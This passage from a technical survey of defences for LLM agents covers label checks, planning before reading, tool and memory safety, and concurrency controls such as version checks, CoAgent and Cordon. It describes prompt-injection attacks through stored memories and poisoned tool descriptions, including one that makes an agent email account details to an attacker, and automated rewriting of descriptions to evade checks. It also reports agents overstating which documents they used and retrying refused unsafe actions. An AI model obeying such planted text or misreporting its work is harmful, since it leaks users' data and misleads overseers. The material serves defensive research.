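2. In a single model call, the planner writes a complete plan. The plan can retrieve a stored value, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between two branches or repeat steps for each item in a list. It can't contain arithmetic or free-form code, so a checker can trace exactly where every value comes from.
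3. The checker confirms that the plan is well formed.
4. The checker works through the plan and computes the label of every value, starting from the labels in the store. If any tool call would break that tool's policy, the checker rejects the whole plan before any tool has run.
5. Ordinary code runs the plan without adding, removing or reordering steps.
6. The orchestrator stores the new results with their descriptions and labels.

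The label check also covers decisions, because a step inside a branch takes on the label of the condition that led to it. The program from the previous section that revealed whether Northgate was on a confidential list would therefore fail the check, unless the company had cleared its email tool for confidential data. SPA is more lenient with text on the user's screen, where it blanks out a forbidden item and shows the rest.

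If any stage fails, the request ends and the planner gets no second attempt. Girrens and Wang argue that a failed tool's output could carry an attacker's text back to the planner, and that repeated feedback from the checker could let a planner adjust an unsafe plan until it passes. The first argument is stronger. Feedback from a check made before any tool runs contains no new outside text, and a plan that passes obeys the policies however many attempts it took. Refusing to replan at that stage helps mainly when the policies have gaps, and it leaves some tasks unfinished that a second plan could have completed. CaMeLoT instead allows replanning and tells its planner which rule a plan would break.

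### The stored invoice on the second day

On Tuesday, SPA's planner sees a description of Northgate's invoice and might write this plan, shown here as Python:

```python
bill = retrieve("northgate_invoice")
pay(account=bill.account_number, amount=bill.amount)
```

The `retrieve` step restores the label from Monday, so both values are untrusted. The payment tool requires trusted inputs, so the checker rejects the plan. The clerk then repeats her request and tells the agent to take the account number from the supplier database. The new plan also fails if it still takes the amount from the invoice, because SPA sets one trust level for all of a tool's inputs.

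| Source of the account number | Source of the amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored invoice | Stored invoice | Refused |
| Supplier database | Stored invoice | Refused |
| Supplier database | The clerk's own words | Allowed |

The clerk can state the £4,200 on Tuesday, or the planner can copy it from her Monday request, since it may read earlier requests. Either way, the payment uses nothing from the stored invoice, so storing it has saved her little work.

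SPA has no step for endorsement. But if the company allows untrusted values on the screen, the clerk can look up the stored account number, confirm it and type it into a new request, where SPA treats it as her own input.

Labels don't help with stale data. If the agent stores an account number from the supplier database on Monday and a colleague corrects the database overnight, the agent's old copy is still labeled as trusted.

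### What SPA achieved in tests

Girrens and Wang built AgentDojo-MQ to test memory, which AgentDojo leaves out. It divides each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests in one session. In one example, the user first asks the agent to find a networking event in the calendar and later asks for the invitees' email addresses. Girrens and Wang mapped by hand which steps depend on which results, and a program used that map to split the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then worded the requests, and Girrens and Wang reviewed them. The planted text is in place from the first request, and AgentDojo's usual checks score the session after the last request.

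All tests used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. Each configuration had 97 runs without an attack and 949 with one. The utility figures in the table come from the runs without an attack.

| Configuration | Utility, one request | Attack success, one request | Utility, several requests | Attack success, several requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values hidden from the planner, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
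| Values hidden, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Stored values shown to the planner, no label checks | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |

With the label checks, the agent failed nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. With single requests, about 53% of runs ended because a plan broke a policy, usually by passing an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted input. Utility fell by 35 percentage points in the Travel suite, 29 in Slack, 25 in Workspace and 6 in Banking.

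The label checks had little measured benefit because attacks rarely succeeded without them. Without the checks, four of the 949 single-request attacks succeeded, all on one banking task. A quarantined model read the planted text, and its answer led to three unauthorised transfers and one changed password. The checks stopped all four. In the test with several requests, the 0.2% success rate represents two runs. Both look like scoring errors, because AgentDojo counted them as successes although SPA had rejected the plans. Planning before reading therefore provided most of the protection against this attack.

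The 0.6% in the last row is poor evidence that a planner can safely read its old notes. Showing the planner stored values raised utility by 3.4 points and attack success by only 0.3 points, but Girrens and Wang call the attack a weak test of delayed injection because it was not written to wait in memory for a later request. The attacks of Yang and colleagues, which could act only through memory, succeeded at least once in 14.5% to 71% of sequences. Nobody has tested SPA against those attacks, and the agents differ too much for a direct comparison. The change in utility was also uneven, with a rise from 56% to 81% in Banking and a fall from 70% to 50% in Travel, which has only 20 tasks.

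The planner could reuse stored values that were hidden from it. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them. Including cases where the earlier request had stored nothing lowers these rates to 80.1% and 73.4%. The planner can therefore usually find the right result from its description, and most of the lost utility comes from policies that forbid the agent from using that result in certain ways.

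To recover some of that loss, Girrens and Wang suggest giving each field its own label and each argument its own requirement. The agent could then take an invoice's reference text from an email while still refusing its account number. They also propose limiting each endorsement to a particular value and purpose.

### Labels on memories that change

SPA stores each result once and keeps its label with it. Most memory systems rewrite what they hold, which makes labels harder to maintain. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can get lost when a model paraphrases or combines texts. The join rule from the previous section prevents this loss, but it could block more of an agent's work over time, because one stranger's email can taint a summary, which can then taint the next.

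MemLineage attaches the label to the memory entry and carries it over when a model derives a new entry from an old one. It can run underneath FIDES, which would then receive labelled memories at the start of each task. The protection fails if an attacker can relabel entries by writing directly to the store without the host noticing.

*Threat Landscape* also recommends safeguards that databases already have, such as version history, expiry dates and rollback. A tamper-evident record shows that an entry has changed, but not whether its content is harmful. An administrator who finds a poisoned memory can restore an earlier snapshot without working out which entries came from which others, but the agent then loses everything legitimate it has learned since that snapshot.

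### Tool descriptions as a second lasting input

A planner that sees no emails or stored values still reads the tool descriptions at the start of every task. Outside companies write many of these descriptions and can change them later.

Shi and colleagues studied an attack in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses other tools. In their example, a user asks for a transfer between two accounts, and the agent also has a backup tool whose description includes a supposed requirement to email account details to a certain address before any transfer. The planner adds an email to its steps and sends the details to the attacker. It never calls the backup tool, so a company that monitors only the tools its agent uses would find nothing wrong with those tools.

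They tested this on AgentDojo by poisoning about 40% of the tools, choosing ones the agent rarely needed. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, 10.3% of attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 19.6% when they poisoned four of the most used tools and added a fake tool with a name close to the attacker's target.

Planning in advance doesn't help here, because the planner reads the hostile text before it writes the plan. Labels may not help either. When SPA's planner writes a fixed value into a plan, the value takes the label of the user's request. An account number copied from a poisoned description would therefore be labeled as if it came from the user.

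As a simple precaution, the orchestrator can keep a reviewed copy of every tool description and reject changes until someone has read them. This prevents a server from changing its descriptions in the middle of a conversation, but it depends on the reviewer spotting malicious instructions, which can resemble legitimate ones. For example, an instruction to call one tool before another can be legitimate if a bank requires an identity check before a transfer.

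### Planning with tools that the agent has yet to find

The planner can avoid installed descriptions altogether if it first decides what tools it would like to have. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, propose a system that does this in five steps:

1. A model reads only the user's request and invents a set of abstract tools, each with a name, a description and the types of its inputs and outputs. For a request to summarise a document, it might invent a document loader and a text summariser.
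2. The planner writes a program that uses the abstract tools.
3. ACE matches each abstract tool to installed ones. It first discards those with dissimilar descriptions, and then a model judges each remaining pair separately and translates between the two sets of inputs and outputs.
4. ACE checks the resulting plan against rules on where information may go. If several versions are possible, it prefers one that needs fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network.
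5. ACE runs each tool in its own isolated environment.

A hostile description can't add a step, because the program exists before any model reads the description. Judging pairs separately also prevents one tool's description from steering the model away from a rival tool. A malicious tool can still be selected if its description presents it as a good document loader, and it can then return a false document.

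InjecAgent is a benchmark with 1,054 attacks hidden in tool output, and none of them made ACE call an attacker's tool. ACE never gives a tool's output to a model, so no model read the hidden instructions. With the best pair of models, ACE chose the right tool and ran it without error in 75.2% of cases.

SPA has an optional mode based on the same idea, and it performed far worse. Utility on AgentDojo was 14.1% without label checks and 6.7% with them. About three quarters of runs ended because SPA could not match an abstract tool to an installed one. Even 14.1% overstates how well the mode worked, since all the successes in Banking came from five tasks whose checks pass before the agent does anything. No attacks succeeded in this mode, but few runs reached a tool call.

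Part of the difference between the two systems comes from the tasks. A typical InjecAgent request needs one tool, whereas AgentDojo tasks often need several, and a single failed match ends the run. ACE found the right match in 82.1% of its cases. If each match in a three-tool plan succeeded independently at that rate, all three would succeed about 55% of the time. SPA's results are well below this, so its smaller model, its matching method or the tools must also have made matching harder. Abstract tools protect the plan, but these results do not yet support using them for multi-step work.

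### Planning separately over two lists of tools

Shi and colleagues take a less drastic approach with a defence called Tool-Guard. It lets the planner read the installed descriptions but separates a tool from the text that may be steering its use. In the transfer example, it works as follows:

1. The planner reads all the descriptions, including the poisoned one, and proposes an email to the attacker.
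2. Before the call runs, a model makes two checks. It asks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far, and whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier tool results. Neither check includes the tool descriptions. The email fails because nobody asked for it.
3. Tool-Guard moves the email tool to a separate list. It does not need to know which description caused the problem.
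4. The planner now plans twice. With only the email tool in view, it answers that no tool is suitable. With only the others, it still reads the poisoned description but has no way to send an email, so it proposes the transfer.
5. The transfer passes both checks and runs.

The email tool stays available for tasks that need it, which matters for utility. The two lists let the agent carry on after the checks stop the attack. When Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the checks but without the lists, attack success stayed at 2.1%, while utility without an attack fell from 72.2% to 55.7%.

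Over five repeated tests, attacks succeeded on average 1.5% of the time with GPT-4o, 0.8% with GPT-4o-mini and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shi and colleagues also used automated methods to rewrite the poisoned descriptions until they evaded the checks. The best of these succeeded in 15.5% of runs without a defence and 2.1% with Tool-Guard. Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent and took about 3.7 times as long. A banking task, for instance, took 15 seconds instead of 4.

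Unlike a label check, Tool-Guard relies on a model's judgement and offers no guarantee. It also treats earlier tool results as a legitimate source of arguments, including the account number on a forged invoice, so it could allow the payment to the attacker. Tool-Guard is therefore better suited to detecting unwanted steps than to detecting wrong values in steps the user wanted.

### Private data that leaks between sessions

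Memory can also leak secrets outside the company. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and retrieves it on the fourth, while writing an operations report that a user requested. The paper's tracking system, NeuroTaint, can still connect the report to the forecast because it saves its record of where data came from at the end of a session and reloads it at the start of the next. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that without compulsory labels on memory, data leaks between sessions by default, because the system can't distinguish one user's preferences from a group's sensitive procedures.

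Commercial services usually give each user a separate memory that no other user can query. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this separation does not keep the contents private, because agents routinely put remembered details into tool calls. For example, a request for a medical appointment can pass a patient's health conditions to an outside booking service. In simulations, a malicious tool could obtain a large share of a user's stored records through such calls, and the leak could continue in later sessions. When many people used the same agent, the records could also be linked to their identities.

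Separate memories control which user can retrieve a record, but not where the agent sends it afterwards. A confidentiality label that stays with the record lets the orchestrator check each tool call as well. SPA uses such labels and limits how confidential each tool's inputs may be. For the accounts agent, such a limit could keep remembered notes about a supplier dispute out of a call to the payment service. The limit works less well when a tool needs sensitive data. A booking service that must receive one health detail needs clearance for health data, and if one label covers the whole category, the service could then receive other health data too.

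## Stale reads and conflicting updates

A value from a trusted source can still be out of date, so neither permissions nor labels stop the accounts agent from sending a payment to the old account number just after a colleague has corrected it.

All programs that share data face this problem, but most hold a value for only a few milliseconds before using it. An agent waits for a model between reading and writing, which can take seconds or minutes.

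### How likely a record is to change

Suppose people change a record at random, $r$ times per minute on average, and $t$ minutes pass between the agent's read and its write. The chance of no change in that time is $e^{-rt}$, so the chance of at least one is:

$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

For a record that changes once every ten minutes on average, $r = 0.1$:

| Gap between reading and writing | Chance that the record has changed |
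|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.17% |
| 10 seconds | 1.7% |
| 2 minutes | 18% |
| 10 minutes | 63% |

The formula assumes that the average rate stays constant and that changes happen independently of each other and of the agent. Neither assumption holds in an office, where people edit records mostly in working hours, and one email from Northgate can prompt a colleague to correct the bill just as the clerk asks the agent to pay it. An attacker can also choose the worst moment for a change.

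If a decision depends on $n$ such records, the rate becomes $nr$, and with ten records the two-minute risk rises from 18% to 86%. If only a share $q$ of changes matters to the decision, the rate of relevant changes is $qr$. When one change in ten matters, the two-minute risk for a single record is only 2%, so a system that rejects the agent's action after any change would do so far more often than necessary.

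### The gap between checking and acting

Security researchers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file and then opens it by name. If an attacker swaps the file behind that name between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers in July 2026 and found only two about this flaw.

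The earlier of the two is by Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*. Their test set, TOCTOU-Bench, consists of 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. They marked 56 of these as vulnerable, because one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. They then tested three defences with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- Prompt rewriting. A model rewrites the user's request to favour single-step actions and fresh checks. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
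- State integrity monitoring. GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions in advance and lists pairs of tools that could form a risky check and use. During a run, the monitor halts the agent when it is about to complete such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's model solutions, but only 14% of those the agent actually planned.
- Tool fusing. The orchestrator replaces a risky pair with one tool that runs both calls without waiting for the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

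With all three defences together, the share of executed runs with the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. The gain was small partly because AgentDojo's requests are explicit, so rewriting them rarely changes the plan. The orchestrator also fuses only the pairs the monitor has listed, and the monitor misses most pairs because it doesn't use the user's request.

The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the 66 tasks, and Lilienthal and Hong do not explain the difference. The 12% may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight is 12% of 66. If so, both percentages leave out most of the flawed runs.

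The shorter gap is the more useful result. It lowers the risk from 0.28% to about 0.01% for a record that changes every ten minutes. But if the fused tool still sends two requests to a service, the record can still change between them.

### Web pages that change while the model thinks

The other study in the survey concerns agents that operate websites. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, although Rashidi describes the flaw as common on "many real websites". The pages changed in three ways:

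- Something moved. For example, a subscription pop-up appeared over the link that the agent was about to click.
- A value changed. The user asked for a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was planning.
- Something expired, such as a one-time password that the agent had not yet submitted.

All ten agents failed when values changed or expired. Three coped with moving elements because they identify a link by its place in the page's code. If the link disappears, their click fails. The other seven click at a position on the screen, so they click whatever is there.

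Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one agent, a sample program from OpenAI. While the model plans, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. Just before the agent acts, the program reads this record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. The flaw appeared in all 14 cases without the check, and a warning in the prompt made no difference. Once the check was added, the flaw appeared in none of them over ten runs each. The check reduced the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13 and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

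These figures show that the check detects changes, but they don't measure whether the agent can still do its work. The page changed in every test, so an agent that refused to act would probably have scored just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent. The remaining 0.13 seconds are hard to exploit, however, because an attacker can't see when the model will finish planning.

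### Locks, version checks and conditions

A browser offers an outside program no way to hold a page still while it acts. Databases do, and an orchestrator can use several methods that are much older than LLM agents:

- Lock the record. The orchestrator reserves the record, reads it, makes the change and releases it. Anyone else who wants to change the record has to wait.
- Check the version. The database gives each record a number that goes up with every change. The orchestrator notes the number when it reads the record, and the database accepts the later write only if the number is the same. Nobody waits, but the agent has to read again if the database refuses.
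- Check the conditions. The database looks again at only the facts on which the decision depended, such as the amount and the approval, and ignores other changes.

Version and condition checks are reliable only if the service performs the check and the change as one operation. If the orchestrator fetches the version number, compares it and then sends the write, another change can still arrive just before the write. Web services can combine the steps using the HTTP standard, which since 1999 has let a program attach a version tag to a request. The server can refuse the request if the tag is out of date.

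### Stopping payment of an amended bill

Suppose Northgate's £4,200 invoice is at version 17 in the company's database. A version check would work as follows:

1. The orchestrator reads the invoice for the agent and stores the number 17 in its own records.
2. The model spends two minutes on the task. Meanwhile, a colleague reduces the bill to £3,900 because some of the paper arrived damaged, and the database raises the version to 18.
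3. The agent proposes a payment of £4,200. Before sending any money, the orchestrator tries to reserve the invoice:

```sql
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paying'
WHERE invoice_id = 'NP-0417' AND version = 17;
```

4. No row matches, so the database changes nothing. The orchestrator sends no payment and reads the invoice again.

The label check would have allowed this payment because the £4,200 came from the clerk's own request. If nobody had amended the invoice, the update would have succeeded and the orchestrator would have sent the money. This is safe only if the database also rejects amendments to an invoice marked "paying".

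The version check prevents conflicting updates in the same way. If a colleague has edited Northgate's record since the agent read it, the database rejects the agent's save.

The account number is in a different table, so the supplier's record needs its own check. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, show how a check across two tables can fail. They set PostgreSQL to delete a file's record only if no other record referred to it. When another program was adding such a reference at the same moment, PostgreSQL deleted the record in all 100 trials, because it used a view of the data taken before the reference became final. There were no wrongful deletions when both programs had to lock the file's record first. The orchestrator should likewise lock the invoice and the supplier's record, compare both versions and then reserve the invoice. Once it has released the locks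 and sent the payment, a correction to the account number is too late to affect that payment.

### How the methods compare

Zheng and colleagues also compared these methods on sixteen database operations, such as granting a role or deleting a file. In the main test, a second program changed the data at the worst possible moment. Some changes made the agent's action unsafe, while others were harmless, such as an updated audit field. Each method faced 3,520 decisions:

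| Method | Unsafe actions carried out | Safe actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Refuse if anything tracked in the database has changed | 0% | 45.5% | 0.13 ms |
| Version check on the record | 0% | 36.4% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the record, then check and write | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

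The mix of harmful and harmless changes was fixed in advance, so the percentages are useful for ranking the methods but not for predicting how often a company would see each outcome. All the methods took less than a millisecond, which is negligible compared with a model call. Locking is this fast only if the orchestrator takes the lock after the model has decided.

A separate check before writing did much better when changes came at random times. With up to sixteen programs each changing data twenty times a second, it allowed unsafe actions in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with up to 66% without a check. Rereading the data just before writing therefore prevents most accidental conflicts, even when the service can't check and write in a single step. It doesn't give the same protection against someone who can choose when the data changes.

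The condition check looks best in the table, but it catches only problems that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that its conditions left out, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it. The condition check let all five through, while the version check stopped the three that changed the record itself. For payments, a version check is usually the better default, because rereading an invoice is a much smaller problem than paying it wrongly. Condition checks suit records that people edit constantly for unrelated reasons.

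The orchestrator must also store the version number itself. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the model wrote in its proposal, the version check let through unsafe actions in 4.9% of cases, compared with none when they used the number stored by the orchestrator. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. If it had seen version 17 but wrote 18, and the record had just moved to version 18, the check passed.

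Models were less likely to retry an unsafe action when the refusal was more detailed. When they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record, they tried the action again in 48.2% of cases. This fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and the current value. The check still blocks these attempts, but each one wastes a model call. In a design that hides outside data from the planner, the orchestrator has to limit refusal messages to safe fields, because they can carry an attacker's text to the planner just as a tool's error messages can.

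### Why waiting and restarting are expensive for agents

When several agents share data, a company could lock everything an agent reads until that agent finishes, or restart the agent whenever something it read has changed. Databases use both approaches, which work well for transactions that last milliseconds.

Restarting and locking both work badly for agents. Under the random-change model, an attempt that takes $T$ minutes finishes without a change with probability $e^{-rT}$, so an agent that restarts after every change needs $e^{rT}$ attempts on average. With one change every ten minutes, a two-minute task needs 1.2 attempts, but a thirty-minute task needs about 20, or ten hours of work. If the agent instead locks the record for thirty minutes, about three edits by other people have to wait.

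Agents also tend to read far more than they use. An agent that searches a whole folder of code would have to lock or recheck every file in it. If two agents lock the same files to read them and then both want to change them, each can end up waiting for the other to release its lock. This is called a deadlock, and the system has to cancel one agent's work to break it.

### CoAgent and repairs by the agent

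*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these costs on Kubernetes, a system that runs a company's software across many machines. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Another had to create a test copy of one of those services, running the same version. The second agent checked the service's version just before the first agent repaired it, and the first agent had listed the services before the copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the copy still ran the faulty version.

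If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the correct version. A result is serializable if running the jobs one at a time, in some order, could have produced it. The faulty copy is not serializable, even though each agent did what it was told. The agents changed different services, so forbidding them to edit the same one would not have helped.

CoAgent aims for a serializable result without making agents wait or start again:

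1. It ranks the agents when they start. The final result should match what they would have produced by running one at a time in that order.
2. An agent that reads a record sees changes by earlier-ranked agents, but not by later-ranked ones.
3. Changes take effect immediately, and each tool comes with a way to undo them. If an earlier-ranked agent's change arrives late, CoAgent undoes the later-ranked changes where necessary and applies them again in order.
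4. When an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked one has read, CoAgent notifies the later one. Its model decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work.
5. An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, waits until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

Notifications go only from earlier-ranked agents to later ones, because two agents that kept reacting to each other's changes might never finish. In the Kubernetes case, the methods gave these results:

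| Method | Time | Version on the test copy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | Correct | No conflict |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty | Neither agent noticed the conflict |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct | A deadlock forced one agent to start again |
| Restart after a conflict | 63.7 s | Correct | One agent discarded about 32 seconds of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | The second agent changed one setting |

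Lyu and colleagues ran ten such pairs of tasks ten times each. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locking was on average 1.04 times as fast as running one agent at a time, with 0.81 deadlocks per run. Restarting was slower than running one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, with 1.15 times as many tokens.

CoAgent's correctness was about 5% below that of running one agent at a time. In five of the hundred runs, the model received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. CoAgent guarantees a serializable result only if the model judges this correctly, so its guarantee is weaker than that of a version check, which needs no judgement. The notifications can also carry outside data into the planner's context, as detailed refusals can.

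The tests cover a narrow range of cases. Lyu and colleagues used two benchmarks whose tasks never conflict, so they wrote the second task in each pair to conflict with the first. The results show how CoAgent handles conflicts between two agents, but not how often conflicts occur or how well it works with many agents. CoAgent would save the accounts agent little time on payments, because those still have to wait for earlier-ranked agents.

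### S-Bus and version checks on everything an agent has read

The version checks above rely on the orchestrator to identify which records a decision used. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that tracks this itself by logging each shared document an agent fetches through it, along with the document's version. When the agent saves its work, the server compares the log with the current versions and rejects the save if anything the agent fetched has changed. The agent then has to read again and redo the affected work.

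In Khan's example, four agents work on one software bug. Two of them read a shared description of the database and start writing code for it. A third then changes the description to a different type of database. Without S-Bus, the first two agents would save code for the wrong type of database and get no error. S-Bus rejects both saves, and the agents can correct their code.

Without this check, 590 of 639 saves in a planning test relied on an outdated view, compared with none of 638 with it. Khan also compared S-Bus with the databases PostgreSQL and Redis. In tests with 427,308 rejected writes, none of the three let an agent silently overwrite another's work. S-Bus's advantage is therefore convenience, since agents don't have to declare what they read.

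However, the log is incomplete. An agent can use a document it fetched many steps ago without requesting it again, so only 26.1% of the references in a single step appeared as requests in that step. Keeping the log for a whole session covers 99.8% of the references that agents report. But agents often claim to have used documents they didn't use, and Khan estimates that the true coverage is below 70%.

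Preventing conflicts did not always improve the work. When each agent wrote its own document, an LLM judge found the documents equally coherent whether the agents used fresh or stale data. When all the agents wrote to one document, S-Bus preserved every contribution, including those that contradicted each other. The judge found contradictions in all of these documents, compared with 85.6% when later saves overwrote earlier ones. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only for agents that write to separate documents.

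Checking only when an agent saves can miss stale reads. In a test from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a support ticket and then revised it. A second agent read the first version and passed its conclusion on without saving anything, so no check took place. An orchestrator can catch such reads by treating a message to another agent as a write.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system for agents that edit shared files. Like CoAgent, it is designed to limit the work an agent has to redo. When STORM rejects an edit, it returns the current file, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of other outdated files. It then briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents do not keep invalidating each other's work. A later section covers another option, giving each agent an isolated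 branch.

### Are most multi-agent failures really concurrency failures?

Groups of agents often perform worse than their designers expect. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these failures, usually blamed on poor communication or coordination, are concurrency failures, in which agents read and change shared data without proper controls. The claim is limited to systems where agents share data that can change during long model calls. For example, if one agent writes code that calls a function while another agent renames that function, the program breaks, although neither agent made a mistake given the code it had read.

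Yang and colleagues argue that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, no matter how good models become at avoiding them. The Kubernetes case supports this, because each step was reasonable given what the agent could see at the time. A more careful model might have checked again before finishing, but another change could still have come after that check.

Their evidence on how common these failures are is weaker. They cite two studies of failed runs and add a "concurrency root" to each type of failure:

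| Type of failure | Share reported | Cause according to Yang and colleagues | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work at cross purposes | 36.9% | Stale or inconsistent data | Unclear instructions or a misunderstood message |
| Agents submit an answer too early | 37.2% | No rule that makes them wait for each other | An agent wrongly judges that the work is done |
| Agents fail to agree | 29.9% | Conflicting data | Agents reason differently from the same facts |

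The studies measured how often each type of failure occurred, but the causes are the position paper's interpretation. Other researchers describe the first study differently. Lyu and colleagues write that conflicts over shared data are only part of its category of agents working at cross purposes. Khan cites it for a consistency-error figure of 23% to 31% in one popular framework. Yang and colleagues themselves complain that current benchmarks can't separate concurrency failures from a lack of ability, so it's also hard to know how many of these failures belong to their category.

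Experiments that change only the controls on shared data are more convincing. In one coding system, agents solved 63.3% of tasks when each worked on its own copy of the code and 55.5% when they shared one. A single agent solved 57.2%, so the group outperformed one agent only when its members worked on separate copies. But isolation only reduced the failure rate from 44.5% to 36.7%, so most of the original failures either had other causes or were conflicts that separate copies could not prevent.

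Some of their other examples are weaker evidence about concurrency. One system solved 22% of tasks with a graph that ordered the work and 10% without it, but removing the graph also removes information about how to divide the work. Another finished in 800 seconds with parallel scheduling and 4,505 seconds without it, which shows a gain in speed, not correctness.

The evidence supports the claim that shared data causes failures that look like poor teamwork, but it doesn't show what share of failures it causes. Researchers could measure that share by repeating tasks that failed in ordinary use, running each several times with the same agents working one at a time. Failures that persist would need another explanation.

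## Staging changes and checking them before they take effect

A version check protects a single write. It doesn't detect when several acceptable calls add up to a harmful task, and it can't undo the first change when the third one fails. A staged write path addresses both problems. The agent proposes its changes, the orchestrator holds them where they have no outside effect, and a validator examines the whole set before the orchestrator releases anything. The idea comes from database transactions, which group changes so that the database either commits them all or discards them all (an abort).

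### A key that travels from a log to a chat message

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe an agent that investigates a service failure:

1. It reads the application's logs, which contain an API key (a password for programs).
2. It runs commands to summarise the failures.
3. It writes a note on how to fix them.
4. It prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call, based on the summary.

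Each call is reasonable by itself, since an engineer would want the agent to read the logs and tell the team. But the summary may contain the key, and the message would then show it to everyone in the channel. A check on the first call can't determine where the log's contents will end up. A check on the fourth call covers only the message, and may detect the key in its original form but probably not after a command has encoded it.

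Chen and colleagues express this limit formally. Let $H$ be the full history of a task and $\pi_M(H)$ the part of it that a check $M$ can see. Suppose $H$ leaks the key and another history $H'$ is harmless, but

$$\pi_M(H) = \pi_M(H')$$

The check lacks the information to tell the two cases apart, so it must either allow the leak or block a harmless message. A more capable model would have the same limitation.

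The confidentiality labels described earlier could also stop this message, since they follow data from the log to the recipient. Staging also lets the orchestrator discard the note and any other file changes, and apply rules to the set of changes, such as a limit on how many files one task may delete.

### How Cordon handles a task

Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction, even if it takes many model calls:

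1. Interception. Cordon catches each tool call just before the orchestrator runs it. At this point the call has a definite tool, arguments and destination but has changed nothing.
2. Record of results. Cordon gives each result a handle. When a later step uses a result, Cordon adds a link, so the record in the example runs from the log to the summary to the Slack message.
3. Shadow copy. The agent's file changes go to a separate copy of the workspace. The agent sees its own changes when it reads a file again, but nobody else does. Commands run in a sandbox, without network access by default.
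4. Outbox. Messages and other outward actions go into a list of pending actions. Each entry records the destination, the content, where the content came from and whether anyone has authorised it.
5. Validation. Cordon checks the record, the file changes and the outbox together. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised destination. Another prevents untrusted text from justifying a sensitive file change.
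6. Commit or abort. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both. It can also hold one action until a person approves it.

In the paper's notation, a transaction $T$ may commit only under three conditions:

$$\mathrm{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \mathrm{valid}(T, C_t) \land \mathrm{staged}(E) \land \mathrm{recoverable}(W, D)$$

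$C_t$ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at time $t$. $E$ is the set of outward actions, and $W$ and $D$ are the file writes and deletions. The first condition uses the rules in force at commit, so a permission withdrawn during the task no longer counts.

In one test, an agent ran a helper command that looked routine but added a line to the settings for SSH, a program for remote logins. The shadow copy showed the changed file, and Cordon blocked the commit. In another test, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work but deleted enough files to exceed a limit. Cordon would presumably also stop a large cleanup that the user wanted, until someone approved it.

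Cordon also keeps a log on disk so that it can recover from a crash. What it does depends on how far the task had got:

- If no command had run, it aborts the task.
- If commands had partly run, it asks a person to review the task, because it can't prove how far they went.
- If validation was under way, it validates again.
- If the commit had begun, it compares the staged files with a list it saved beforehand. It finishes the commit if they match and rolls back if they don't.

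This procedure is enough for files, which Cordon controls. An action that has already left the outbox needs different treatment, because Cordon can't undo its effects in an outside service.

### Changes that can be undone, delayed or neither

The orchestrator can't stage every change in the same way. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, classify changes by whether anyone can undo them and whether they can wait. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, add actions that can't wait because the agent needs the reply. Together they give three broad kinds:

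| Kind of change | Example | Before validation | If validation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Make a refundable hotel booking | Carry it out and save a way to undo it | Undo it |
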